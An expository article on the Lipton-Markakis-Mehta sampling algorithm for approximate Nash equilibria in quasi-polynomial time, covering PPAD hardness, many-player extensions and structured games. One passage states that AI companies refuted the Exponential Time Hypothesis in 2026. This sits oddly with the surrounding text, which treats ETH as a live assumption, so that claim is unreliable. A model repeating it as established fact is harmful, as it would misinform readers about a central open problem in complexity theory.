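# Quasi-Polynomial Time for Approximate Nash Equilibria: The Algorithms, Their Common Form and the Evidence for a Barrier

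## Games, approximate equilibria and running times

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one for each player in a game, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has one, if players may choose their strategies at random. His proof does not show how to find an equilibrium quickly, and for two players with n strategies each, no known method finds an exact one in less than exponential time. An approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy alone, is much easier to find. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta published an algorithm in 2003 that finds one in time $n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)}$.

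This running time is unusual because it grows faster than any polynomial in n but much more slowly than an exponential, and few natural problems seem to belong in that gap. Researchers have tried to reduce it to a polynomial and to prove that nobody can. Nearly the same running time has also appeared for problems with no obvious link to games.

### A game with two strategies each

A bimatrix game has two players, Alice and Bob, each with n strategies and an n×n payoff table. Alice picks a row and Bob simultaneously picks a column, and each receives the payoff in that cell of their own table. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1. This loses no generality, since shifting and rescaling a player's payoffs doesn't change the exact equilibria.

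A standard example with n = 2 appears in Roughgarden's *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2017). Two friends want to have dinner together, but Alice prefers Italian food and Bob prefers Thai. With the payoffs halved to fit the unit interval, the game looks like this (Alice's payoff first, then Bob's):

| | Bob: Italian | Bob: Thai |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: Italian** | 1, ½ | 0, 0 |
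| **Alice: Thai** | 0, 0 | ½, 1 |

If both go to the Italian restaurant, neither gains by switching alone, so that is an equilibrium. Both going to the Thai restaurant is another. In the third, both players randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's n strategies, and its support is the set of strategies with positive probability. Suppose Bob goes Thai with probability ⅔. Then Alice's expected payoff is ⅓ × 1 = ⅓ at the Italian restaurant and ⅔ × ½ = ⅓ at the Thai one, so she is indifferent and may as well randomise too. If she goes Italian with probability ⅔, Bob is also indifferent, and the pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium. The friends then eat apart with probability 5/9, and each expects ⅓, which is less than either would get at the other two equilibria.

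Alice's indifference is a general feature. At an exact equilibrium, every strategy in a player's support must be a best response to what the other player does. Once you know the two supports, the remaining conditions on the probabilities are linear, and a linear program solves them in polynomial time. A crude algorithm therefore tries every pair of supports, which takes about $2^{2n}$ linear programs (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007, *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*). Zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, don't need this search, because a single linear program finds an equilibrium.

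### Two kinds of approximation

Write x and y for the mixed strategies of Alice and Bob, and A and B for their payoff tables, so that Alice's expected payoff is $x^{T}Ay$ and Bob's is $x^{T}By$. The pair (x, y) is an ε-Nash equilibrium if

$$x^{T}Ay \ge x'^{T}Ay-\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad x^{T}By \ge x^{T}By'-\varepsilon$$

for all alternative mixed strategies x′ and y′. In the dinner game, let both friends toss a fair coin. Alice expects ¼ × 1 + ¼ × ½ = ⅜. If she went Italian for certain she would expect ½, a gain of ⅛, and Bob's position is the mirror image. The coin tosses therefore form a ⅛-Nash equilibrium, although they match none of the three exact ones. In general an ε-Nash equilibrium need not lie anywhere near an exact one, a point that Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, take care to make.

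A player in an ε-Nash equilibrium may sometimes use a strategy that is much worse than their best response. Suppose Bob always goes to the Italian restaurant, and Alice goes there 99 times in 100 and to the Thai one otherwise. Alice's expected payoff is 0.99 when she could have 1, and Bob can't gain by switching, so the pair is a 0.01-Nash equilibrium. But whenever Alice goes to the Thai restaurant, she gets 0 instead of 1. A *well-supported* ε-Nash equilibrium requires every strategy in a player's support to have an expected payoff within ε of that player's best response, so this pair doesn't qualify for any ε below 1.

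Every well-supported ε-Nash equilibrium is an ε-Nash equilibrium, and Chen and colleagues show how to turn an ε²/8-Nash equilibrium into a well-supported ε-Nash equilibrium. A strategy is bad if its payoff is at least ε/2 below the player's best. Alice has at most ε/4 of her probability on bad strategies, because moving it to her best response would gain her at least ε/2 per unit of probability, and she can gain at most ε²/8 in total. The same holds for Bob. The conversion deletes the bad strategies and spreads their probability over the others. Since this moves at most ε/4 of Bob's probability, each of Alice's payoffs shifts by at most ε/4, and the gap between any two of them by at most ε/2. Any strategy that trails her best by more than ε afterwards must have trailed by more than ε/2 before, so it was already deleted.

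For a fixed ε, replacing ε with ε²/8 hardly matters. It does matter when we need to know exactly how a running time depends on ε, because this conversion turns 1/ε² into 64/ε⁴. The scale of the payoffs matters too. When payoffs run from −1 to 1, as in Roughgarden's lectures, an error of ε corresponds to an error of ε/2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### A search that always succeeds

Approximate equilibria matter mainly because exact ones appear hard to find. The evidence for this hardness is unusual because Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has an equilibrium, whereas the familiar hard problems of computer science typically ask whether a solution exists.

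NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. The standard example is satisfiability (SAT): given a logical formula, find true-or-false values for its variables that make it true, or report that none exist. Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou found a short argument, which Roughgarden sets out, that equilibrium search is almost certainly not NP-complete. A proof that it is NP-hard would need two fast procedures, one that turns any formula into a game and another that turns any equilibrium of that game into values that make the formula true or, if there are none, into the answer "no".

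If the formula is unsatisfiable, its game still has an equilibrium, because every game has one. Anyone given that equilibrium can rebuild the game, check the equilibrium and run the second procedure to get the answer "no". The equilibrium is therefore a short, checkable proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. If every unsatisfiable formula had such a proof, NP would equal its complementary class coNP, which very few complexity theorists expect.

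Papadimitriou proposed instead to classify problems that always have a solution by the reason the solution exists. His class PPAD (for "polynomial parity argument, directed version") rests on a fact about directed graphs in which every vertex has at most one incoming and at most one outgoing edge. Such a graph consists of separate paths and cycles. Each path has two ends, so if the graph contains one path end, it must contain another.

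In End-of-Line, the problem that defines the class, one end is given and the task is to find any other. This would be trivial if the graph were written out in full, but the input is a pair of circuits, S and P, that compute a vertex's alleged successor and predecessor from its name. An edge runs from v to w exactly when S(v) = w and P(w) = v. If names have 100 bits, the graph has $2^{100}$ vertices, about $10^{30}$, while the circuits may be quite small.

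In a small example with 3-bit names, the edges are 000 → 101 → 011, 110 → 010, and the cycle 001 → 100 → 111 → 001. The known end is 000, and the valid answers are the other three ends, 011, 110 and 010. The number of valid answers is always odd. Following the path from 000 leads to 011, but on a large graph such a walk can take exponentially many steps. PPAD contains every problem that reduces to End-of-Line in polynomial time, and a problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if End-of-Line also reduces to it in polynomial time. Goldberg's *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) lists finding market equilibria and envy-free ways to cut a cake among the other problems in the class.

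Nobody has proved that PPAD contains a hard problem. In a shorter account for non-specialists, also titled *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou concede that PPAD could turn out to be easy even if P ≠ NP. They doubt this because a fast algorithm would have to find shortcuts through exponentially long paths in every graph that small circuits can describe.

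Nash proved that equilibria exist using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that every continuous map from a cube (or any similar solid region) to itself leaves some point unmoved. In two dimensions, such a point can be found approximately by cutting a square into tiny triangles and giving each corner one of three colours according to the direction in which the map pushes it. A triangle with all three colours has corners pushed in conflicting directions, and since the map cannot change much over so short a distance, it hardly moves them. Stepping between triangles across edges with one red and one yellow end traces the paths of an End-of-Line graph, and the ends of these paths are the three-coloured triangles. This puts equilibrium search in PPAD.

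Proving completeness requires the reverse, constructing a game whose equilibria must carry out the computation of an arbitrary pair of circuits. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2005), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, built such games with four players, and two teams independently reduced the number to three. The two-player case looked different because two-player games always have equilibria with rational probabilities, which three-player games may lack, and methods close to linear programming apply to them. Researchers had conjectured that a polynomial-time algorithm existed for this case, but a few months after the first proof circulated, Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved it PPAD-complete as well.

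They and Shang-Hua Teng then extended the result to approximation, showing that finding an $n^{-c}$-approximate Nash equilibrium of a bimatrix game is PPAD-complete for any constant c > 0. The constant c can be arbitrarily small because adding useless strategies to a hard game increases n without changing ε, so ε equals $n^{-c}$ for the new n with a smaller exponent c. This padding never makes ε constant if it increases n only polynomially, so the question stayed open for constant ε.

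The results above concern additive error. Error can also be relative, with ε measuring a player's possible gain as a fraction of the best available payoff. Daskalakis (2013), in *On the Complexity of Approximating a Nash Equilibrium*, proved the well-supported relative version PPAD-complete for every constant ε below 1, in games with payoffs between −1 and 1. A quasi-polynomial algorithm for this version would therefore give one for every problem in PPAD. He illustrates the difference with a poker player who could raise her expected winnings from 1 million dollars to 1.1 million, or could turn an expected loss of 100,000 dollars into zero. Additive error treats the two cases alike because the gain is 100,000 dollars in both.

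### Reading the exponent

Running times are easy to compare when written as powers of two, with logarithms to base 2. A polynomial such as n³ is $2^{3\log n}$, where log n appears to the first power. An exponential is $2^{n^a}$ for some constant a > 0. Quasi-polynomial time covers $2^{(\log n)^c}$ for any constant c, and $n^{\log n} = 2^{(\log n)^2}$ is the case c = 2. The values at n = 1,000 are as follows.

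| Running time | Steps at n = 1,000 | Factor when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| n³ | $10^{9}$ | 8 |
| $n^{\log n}$ | about $8\times10^{29}$ | 2,000,000 |
| $2^n$ | about $10^{301}$ | about $10^{301}$ |

At $n = 1000$, a machine that performs a billion steps a second finishes $n^3$ steps in one second but would need some 25 trillion years for $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps. Quasi-polynomial time is closer to polynomial than to exponential time as $n$ grows, but it does not guarantee a usable program. The constant hidden by the $O$ in the exponent also matters a great deal. Replacing the base-2 logarithm with the natural logarithm, for example, would reduce the number of steps from about $8\times10^{29}$ to about $5\times10^{20}$.

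Since $n = 2^{\log n}$, the bound for approximate equilibria is

$$n^{\log n/\varepsilon^2} = 2^{(\log n)^2/\varepsilon^2}.$$

The "log squared" in this literature is thus log² n, where n is the number of strategies, and the dependence on ε in the exponent is 1/ε². There is also a bound with log²(1/ε) in the exponent, but it is for anonymous games, which have many players with few strategies each and in which a player's payoff depends only on how many of the others choose each strategy.

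The factor 1/ε² greatly increases the running time. At n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, taking the hidden constant as 1, the bound is about $2^{9900}$. Trying all pairs of supports takes only $2^{2000}$ linear programs and yields an exact equilibrium. By the same estimate, the approximate method is faster at ε = 0.1 only once n passes roughly 8,500. If ε shrinks like $n^{-c}$, the exponent becomes $n^{2c}(\log n)^2$ and the running time is exponential again, consistent with the PPAD-completeness of that case.

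Researchers therefore usually fix ε first and let n grow. A polynomial-time approximation scheme, or PTAS, runs in polynomial time for every fixed ε. The degree of the polynomial may depend on ε in any way, so a running time of $n^{1/\varepsilon^2}$ would qualify. A quasi-polynomial-time approximation scheme, or QPTAS, needs only quasi-polynomial time for every fixed ε, and the 2003 algorithm is one. A *fully* polynomial scheme must be polynomial in 1/ε as well as in n. Chen and colleagues' theorem rules out a fully polynomial scheme for bimatrix games unless all PPAD problems have polynomial-time algorithms. It does not rule out a PTAS, and Rubinstein's *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) describes the existence of one as the central open problem of the preceding decade in equilibrium computation. Many expected a PTAS to exist, partly because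 natural problems that require quasi-polynomial time seemed so rare.

Proving a negative answer requires a more precise tool than completeness. If End-of-Line reduced in polynomial time to finding an ε-Nash equilibrium for some constant ε, the QPTAS would solve every problem in PPAD in quasi-polynomial time. Similarly, a polynomial-time reduction from SAT to any problem with a quasi-polynomial algorithm would put all of NP in quasi-polynomial time. A hardness proof here must therefore assume more about a problem's running time than that it is not polynomial.

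The usual choice was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. In 3SAT, a form of SAT, the formula is a list of conditions, each satisfied when at least one of three variables or their negations is true. ETH states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3SAT with m variables needs time $2^{cm}$. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with a faster algorithm, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) then gave a second refutation.

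## Finding an equilibrium by sampling and exhaustive search

The algorithm that achieves the bound $n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)}$ lists every pair of mixed strategies of a certain simple form and tests each pair until it finds an ε-Nash equilibrium. The hard part is proving that the list always contains one. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003) proved this in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies* by randomly sampling from an exact equilibrium.

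The simple form is the k-uniform strategy, which picks an entry uniformly at random from a list of k pure strategies, with repeats allowed. With k = 10, a list that has "Thai" seven times and "Italian" three times gives them probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Every probability in a k-uniform strategy is a multiple of 1/k, and the support has at most k members.

The theorem reads as follows. Let (x\*, y\*) be any Nash equilibrium of a bimatrix game with payoffs between 0 and 1, and let ε > 0. Then for every

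$$k \ge \frac{12\ln n}{\varepsilon^2}$$

there is a pair of k-uniform strategies $(\hat x,\hat y)$ that is an ε-Nash equilibrium and gives each player a payoff within ε of what that player receives at (x\*, y\*).

The dinner game illustrates the idea. At its mixed equilibrium, each friend picks their own favourite with probability ⅔. Suppose ten draws from each mix give Alice a list with six Italians and Bob a list with seven Thais. Against Bob's list, Alice gets 0.3 from the Italian restaurant and 0.35 from the Thai one. Picking at random from her own list gives her 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.32, so she could gain 0.03 by switching to Thai. Bob gets 0.37 when he could have 0.40. The two lists therefore form a 0.03-Nash equilibrium.

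### Why a small sample is enough

The proof rests on an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. If $Z_1,\dots,Z_k$ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, each with mean μ, then

$$\Pr\left[\,\left|\tfrac1k(Z_1+\dots+Z_k)-\mu\right|\ge t\,\right]\le 2e^{-2kt^2}.$$

In a thousand tosses of a fair coin, for instance, the share of heads differs from 1/2 by 0.05 or more with probability at most $2e^{-5}$, or about 1.3%.

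Now draw k strategies independently from Bob's equilibrium mix y\* and let $\hat y$ be uniform over the resulting list. Fix one of Alice's rows, i. Her expected payoff from that row against $\hat y$, written $(A\hat y)_i$, is the average of k entries in her payoff table, one for each of Bob's draws. Each entry lies between 0 and 1 and has mean $(Ay^*)_i$. Hoeffding's inequality with t = ε/2 therefore gives

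$$\Pr\left[\,|(A\hat y)_i-(Ay^*)_i|\ge \varepsilon/2\,\right]\le 2e^{-k\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

The same holds for each of Bob's columns when we sample from Alice's mix. That makes 2n comparisons. By the union bound, the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities, which is $4n\,e^{-k\varepsilon^2/2}$. When k is at least 12 ln n/ε², the exponential is at most $n^{-6}$ and the sum is at most $4n^{-5}$. This is below 1 for every n ≥ 2, so there is at least one sample for which every comparison holds.

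Such a sample is an ε-equilibrium. Let v be Alice's payoff at the exact equilibrium. Against y\*, no row earns her more than v, and every row in her support earns exactly v. Her sampled list contains only rows from that support. Replacing y\* with $\hat y$ changes each row's payoff by less than ε/2, so every row on her list still earns more than v − ε/2, and no row earns more than v + ε/2. Her payoff is therefore within ε/2 of v, and she cannot gain more than ε by deviating. Every row on her list is also within ε of the best row. The same reasoning applies to Bob, so the pair is also well-supported.

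This last step follows *Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application* (Babichenko, Barman and Peretz, 2013). Lipton and colleagues used a longer argument that needs a larger constant. They bounded the change in each player's own payoff separately and split the allowance for it into two parts of ε/4, which weakens the exponent from kε²/2 to kε²/8. They also counted the probability of this failure once for every possible deviation. The resulting sum contains a term $8n\,e^{-k\varepsilon^2/8}$, so the constant has to exceed 8. With their constant of 12, the sum they print is below 1 only for n ≥ 66, so the proof as printed doesn't cover smaller n. The shorter argument doesn't have this gap and needs only k > 2 ln(4n)/ε².

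The factor 1/ε² comes from the accuracy required of each comparison. The exponent in Hoeffding's inequality contains the square of the tolerated error t, so halving t takes four times as many draws. The factor log n comes from the number of deviations. The probability that a comparison fails shrinks exponentially in k, so the number of draws needed grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons.

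If the goal is only to preserve the players' payoffs, without limiting their incentive to deviate, the sample size needs no logarithmic factor and doesn't depend on the size of the game. Lipton and colleagues show that for any pair of mixed strategies, equilibrium or not, and any k ≥ 5/ε², some pair of k-uniform strategies gives both players nearly the same payoffs. At ε = 0.1, 500 draws per player are enough. Because the new pair need not be an equilibrium, Lipton and colleagues imagine the players signing a treaty to play it, with each watching for breaches by the other.

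The sampled strategies can be very different from the originals. If y\* is uniform over a million strategies, a list of 16,579 of them (the theorem's figure for ε = 0.1) leaves out more than 98% of what Bob plays at the equilibrium, but a suitable sample still gives Alice nearly the same payoffs. The 2003 paper explains why the theorem can't be proved by finding small-support strategies whose probabilities are close to the equilibrium's. Logarithmic support is always enough to match each single probability to within 1/log n, but this doesn't guarantee an ε-Nash equilibrium for a fixed ε. Keeping the *sum* of all the differences small would guarantee one, but small-support strategies can't do this when the equilibrium strategy is uniform over many strategies.

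### The search

The theorem leads to an algorithm that lists all k-uniform strategies for each player, where k is the smallest whole number that is at least 12 ln n/ε². For each pair of strategies, it computes what Alice would earn from each row and Bob from each column, and accepts the pair if neither could gain more than ε by switching. Checking single rows and columns is enough, because a mixed strategy earns only an average of what its rows or columns earn. Testing one pair takes on the order of n² arithmetic operations.

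The order of a list doesn't matter, so each player has $\binom{n+k-1}{k}$ k-uniform strategies, which is at most $n^k$. The number of pairs is therefore at most

$$n^{2k}\approx n^{24\ln n/\varepsilon^2}=n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)}.$$

The equilibrium (x\*, y\*) is used only in the proof. The algorithm never samples from it and can be run without knowing it. Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, and the sampling argument then shows that the list contains a suitable pair. The search may well stop at a different pair that also passes and is unrelated to (x\*, y\*).

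The list of candidates also depends only on n and ε, and the payoff tables are used only to test the candidates. Lipton (2009), in *Rumors and Playing Games*, saw this as the method's limitation, citing a result of Daskalakis and Papadimitriou that good approximations require examining the structure of the payoffs. He said the major open problem was whether time $n^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ is possible. A reader replied that $n^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ seemed the more natural target, since it removes the logarithm from the exponent. Lipton answered that he and his colleagues had tried to apply the sampling idea recursively, hoping to reduce log n to log log n, and "could not make it work".

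As of 2026, the search still has the best known running time for general bimatrix games and arbitrary ε. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, proved under two conjectures about PPAD that no algorithm can improve the exponent (log n)/ε² by any fixed power when ε shrinks slowly as n grows.

### When the sample is smaller than the game

At n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1 the theorem requires k ≥ 8,290, more than eight times the number of strategies each player has, so it gives no useful bound on the size of the support. The search would have to check about $2^{9100}$ pairs of mixed strategies, while the exact method of trying all pairs of supports checks about $2^{2000}$. But the required k grows so slowly with n that in large enough games it is smaller than the number of strategies.

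| n | k from 12 ln n/ε², ε = 0.1 | k from 2 ln(4n)/ε², ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,290 | 1,659 |
| 10,000 | 11,053 | 2,120 |
| 100,000 | 13,816 | 2,580 |
| 1,000,000 | 16,579 | 3,041 |

With the published constant and ε = 0.1, k falls below n at about n = 11,200, but there are fewer candidate pairs than support pairs only above about n = 44,000. (The earlier figure of 8,500 assumed that the hidden constant in the exponent was 1.) With the smaller sample size in the last column, these thresholds drop to about 1,800 and 7,000. Even at n = 7,000, the search would have about $2^{14000}$ pairs to check, so its advantage over exact methods is of no practical use there.

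The published k is smaller than n only if ε exceeds $\sqrt{12\ln n/n}$, which is about 0.29 at n = 1,000 and about 0.013 at n = 1,000,000. At n = 1,000, this leaves only values of ε between about 0.29 and 0.31, because *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for any ε above roughly 0.31. The sampling theorem is useful for small, fixed ε in very large games.

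### Matching the payoffs of a chosen equilibrium

Many games have several equilibria with very different payoffs. The theorem applies to each of them, so a search that continues past the first success to the end of the list finds an approximate counterpart for every exact equilibrium. Both players' payoffs in the counterpart are within ε of their payoffs in the exact equilibrium. Lipton and colleagues note that, given the payoffs of a particular equilibrium, the algorithm can look for an approximate one that matches them.

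The equilibria of a game can differ in welfare, meaning the sum of the payoffs. In the dinner game, the total is 1½ when the friends go to the same restaurant for certain and only ⅔ at the mixed equilibrium. The search can look for high welfare by keeping the pair with the highest total among those that pass the test. That total is at least the best exact equilibrium's total minus 2ε, and it may be higher than the total at any exact equilibrium. Finding this pair takes no more time than the original search, whereas it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has an exact Nash equilibrium with a given total payoff.

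The 2003 paper applies this to a theorem of Adrian Vetta's about games in which the players' choices together produce a social benefit with diminishing returns. Under some further conditions, every Nash equilibrium of such a game achieves at least half of the best possible benefit. With m players, the search finds an ε-Nash equilibrium whose benefit is at least half of the best possible, minus mε.

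### Forerunners in zero-sum games

Ingo Althöfer introduced the sampling step in *On sparse approximations to randomized strategies and convex combinations* (1994), before it was used for general games. He proved that any mixed strategy over the columns of an n×n table with entries between 0 and 1 can be replaced by one that uses only O(ln n/ε²) columns, changing each row's average by at most ε. This is the first half of the proof above, and it doesn't involve equilibrium. *Computing sparse approximations deterministically* (1996) gives an algorithm that finds the sparse strategy without random draws.

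Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, found the same result independently and also published it in 1994. The *value* of a zero-sum game is the expected payment when both players play optimally. They showed that if the opponent has n strategies and k ≥ ln n/(2ε²), a player has a k-uniform strategy that guarantees a result within ε of the value. At n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1 this is 346 draws, far fewer than for a general game. Part of the difference arises because the guarantee concerns one player at a time. When both players use such strategies their errors add up, so to form an ε-Nash equilibrium each must be within ε/2 of optimal. That requires k ≥ 2 ln n/ε², almost the same as the 2 ln(4n)/ε² for general games.

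A linear program already solves a zero-sum game of this size quickly. Lipton and Young instead wanted short descriptions of good strategies in games too large to write down, such as one in which one player picks a small circuit and the other picks an input for it to classify. They deduced that, for every yes-or-no problem, if s is well below the size of the smallest correct circuit, there is a list of 9s inputs on which every circuit of size s gets at least a sixth wrong.

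In zero-sum games, players can also reach such strategies without a search. In smooth fictitious play, which Roughgarden describes, they play the game repeatedly, each time choosing at random with a strong bias towards whatever would have done best against the opponent's past play. After O(log n/ε²) rounds, the same number as the theorem's sample size, their average strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium, and the process takes polynomial time. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley gave an early sign that general games behave differently by finding a 3×3 game in which the unsmoothed version never converges to an equilibrium.

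Althöfer had claimed, without giving details, that a similar sparsity result holds for two-player games that are not zero-sum. Lipton and colleagues mention this claim, but add that the existence of ε-Nash equilibria with the right payoffs does not seem to follow directly from the result on near-optimal zero-sum strategies. Babichenko and Peretz (2018) note in *Approximate Nash Equilibria via Sampling* that Althöfer also gave zero-sum games showing that supports of order log n are unavoidable.

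### Many players

Let the game now have m players, each with n strategies. Every player's payoff depends on all m choices, so a full description of the game has $N = m\,n^m$ entries. The 2003 paper extends the theorem to this case with

$$k \ge \frac{3m^2\ln(m^2 n)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

At m = 2 the leading factor is 12 again. The m² appears because the proof replaces the players' mixes by samples one at a time. Each replacement can use only about ε/m of the permitted error, and Hoeffding's inequality squares that. The bound remains logarithmic in n but grows quickly with the number of players, and the paper doubts that sampling could do better. Sébastien Hémon, Michel de Rougemont and Miklos Santha nevertheless lowered the dependence to O(m log n) for fixed ε in 2008. Babichenko and colleagues then brought it down to

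$$k > \frac{8(\ln n+\ln m-\ln\varepsilon+\ln 8)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

which is O((log n + log m)/ε²) apart from the small term in ln(1/ε). For 20 players with two strategies each and ε = 0.1, the 2003 formula requires about 802,000 draws per player and the newer one 6,457.

Their improvement replaces all the opponents at once. Suppose Alice faces Bob and Carol, who each have a list of k sampled strategies. Her payoff from a given row is an average over all k² pairs of one strategy from Bob's list and one from Carol's. These pairs are not independent, because each of Bob's draws occurs in k of them, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly. But we can arrange the pairs in a k×k grid and split it into k diagonals that wrap around at the edge. Each draw occurs exactly once along a diagonal, so the diagonal's k pairs are independent samples from the true equilibrium play. By Hoeffding's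 inequality, each diagonal's average is off by ε/4 or more with probability at most $2e^{-k\varepsilon^2/8}$.

The diagonals depend on one another, but the argument does not require independence. The expected fraction of bad diagonals is at most $2e^{-k\varepsilon^2/8}$, so by Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity rarely exceeds a large multiple of its mean) the probability that more than a fraction ε/4 of them are bad is at most $8e^{-k\varepsilon^2/8}/\varepsilon$. If no more than that fraction are bad, the bad diagonals shift Alice's average by at most ε/4 and the good ones by at most another ε/4. With more opponents the grid has more dimensions, but the estimate stays the same. The number of players enters only through the union bound over all mn deviations, so it appears inside a logarithm.

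Babichenko and colleagues propose using the result to test whether players in an experiment are at equilibrium. If the same people repeatedly play a game according to a Nash equilibrium that an observer does not know, then after O(log n + log m) rounds the frequencies the observer has recorded form an ε-Nash equilibrium with probability close to 1. Halving the chance that they do not requires only 8 ln 2/ε² more rounds, about 555 at ε = 0.1.

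For the running time, the search now goes through all combinations of m k-uniform strategies, of which there are at most $n^{mk}$, and this is at most $N^k$. In general k can be as large as order log N, which gives the familiar $N^{O(\log N)}$. Two-player games are of this kind. If n is at most polynomial in the number of players, however, k is of order log m for fixed ε. Since log N is at least m for n ≥ 2, log m is at most log log N, and the search takes time

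$$N^{O(\log\log N)}.$$

When each player has a constant number of strategies, the k-uniform strategies can be counted more precisely. For example, a player with two strategies and k = 6,457 has only 6,458 k-uniform strategies, one for each multiple of 1/k from 0 to 1, while the crude bound is $2^{6457}$. The more precise count reduces the running time to $N^{O(\log\log\log N)}$, which is still slightly more than polynomial.

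If k didn't have to grow with m, that last factor would vanish and games with a constant number of strategies would have a polynomial-time algorithm. Arieli and Babichenko (2017), in *Simple approximate equilibria in games with many players*, prove that k doesn't have to grow with m for a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which a fraction δ of the players may be unsatisfied. There $k \ge 32(\ln 8+\ln n-\ln\varepsilon-\ln\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ is enough for any number of players, because the proof doesn't need every player's sample to succeed at once. For ordinary ε-Nash equilibria, they could neither prove nor disprove that a constant k suffices.

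They did find games in which rounding each probability in the exact equilibrium up or down to a neighbouring multiple of 1/k cannot give a 0.1-Nash equilibrium unless k grows at least like √(log m). These games still have approximate equilibria on the grid of multiples of 1/k, but far from the exact one. For one special class of games, the claim that a constant k works near every exact equilibrium is equivalent to a case of the Beck–Fiala conjecture, a 1981 problem about how evenly one can split many overlapping sets in two.

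## Games whose structure makes the exponent smaller

The 2003 search runs in time $2^{O((\log n)^2/\varepsilon^2)}$. Up to a constant, the exponent is the number of draws per player, about log n/ε², times the log n bits needed to name each drawn strategy. Some classes of games have a structure that shrinks one of these two factors, often by enough to give polynomial time for every fixed ε. In most of these classes, the structure is in the sum of the two payoff tables.

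### Guessing one vector

Take any pair of mixed strategies (x, y) and add up what Alice and Bob could each gain by deviating:

$$\ell(x,y)=\max_i (Ay)_i+\max_j (x^{T}B)_j-x^{T}(A+B)y.$$

Neither gain can be negative, so the total is 0 exactly at the Nash equilibria, and a pair with a total of at most ε is an ε-Nash equilibrium. A linear program can handle the first two terms because each is the largest of n linear expressions. The last term is difficult because it multiplies Alice's unknown probabilities by Bob's.

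Let C be the table A + B with 1 subtracted from every cell. Its entries lie between −1 and 1, and $x^{T}(A+B)y = 1 + x^{T}Cy$. In a zero-sum game rescaled to payoffs between 0 and 1, the two payoffs in each cell add up to 1, so C is zero, the difficult term $x^{T}Cy$ vanishes, and a single linear program finds an equilibrium. In other games, Bob's strategy affects the difficult term only through the vector Cy. If we knew this vector for some equilibrium, we could substitute it as a constant, and the problem would be linear again.

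In the dinner game, C has ½ in the cells where the friends meet and −1 in the others. At the mixed equilibrium Bob chooses Italian with probability ⅓, so Cy = (−½, 0). Only one y gives that vector, so fixing Cy also fixes y. The linear program then returns a strategy in which Alice chooses Italian with probability ⅔, and the total gain is exactly 0.

An approximate guess is good enough. Alon, Lee and Shraibman, in *The cover number of a matrix and its algorithmic applications*, set out the method in general form:

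1. List a set of vectors u such that, for every mixed strategy y, some u on the list differs from Cy by at most ε/2 in every coordinate. Such a list is a cover.
2. For each u, solve the linear program that minimises $\max_i (Ay)_i+\max_j (x^{T}B)_j-1-x^{T}u$ over x and y, subject to every coordinate of Cy lying within ε/2 of u.
3. Stop when the minimum is at most ε/2 and output that x and y.

To see that some u succeeds, let (x\*, y\*) be an exact equilibrium and u a vector on the list close enough to Cy\* that the pair satisfies the constraint. The objective would be 0 at this pair if it used Cy\* instead of u. Since x\* is a probability distribution, replacing Cy\* with u changes the objective by at most ε/2, so the program's minimum is at most ε/2. Replacing u with the true Cy in the program's solution adds at most another ε/2, so the total gain is at most ε.

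The running time is the length of the cover times a polynomial. Cy is an average of the columns of C weighted by Bob's probabilities, so the sampling argument applies to it. Some average of $8\ln(2n)/\varepsilon^2$ columns, with repeats allowed, matches Cy to within ε/2 in all n coordinates. Trying all lists of that length takes time $n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)}$, the same as before.

### Averages that ignore the dimension

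The convex hull of a set of vectors consists of all their weighted averages. Carathéodory's theorem states that in d dimensions, every point of the hull is a weighted average of at most d + 1 of the vectors. This gives an exact algorithm for games in which both payoff tables have small rank r, meaning that every row is a linear combination of r of the rows. Alice's payoff vectors Ay then lie in an r-dimensional space, so Bob can mix at most r + 1 of his equilibrium strategies without changing any of Alice's payoffs. Alice can do the same, so trying all pairs of supports of size at most r + 1 finds an exact equilibrium.

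Barman (2014), in *Approximating Nash Equilibria and Dense Subgraphs*, used an approximate version in which the dimension plays no part. It measures distance by the p-norm,

$$\|v\|_p=\Big(\sum_i |v_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

For p = 2 this is the ordinary length of a vector. As p grows, it falls towards the largest absolute value of any coordinate but never below it.

The theorem concerns a set of vectors whose p-norms are at most γ, for some p ≥ 2, and a point μ in their convex hull. For every ε > 0, some list of

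$$k=\frac{4p\gamma^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

of the vectors, with repeats allowed, has an average within ε of μ in the p-norm.

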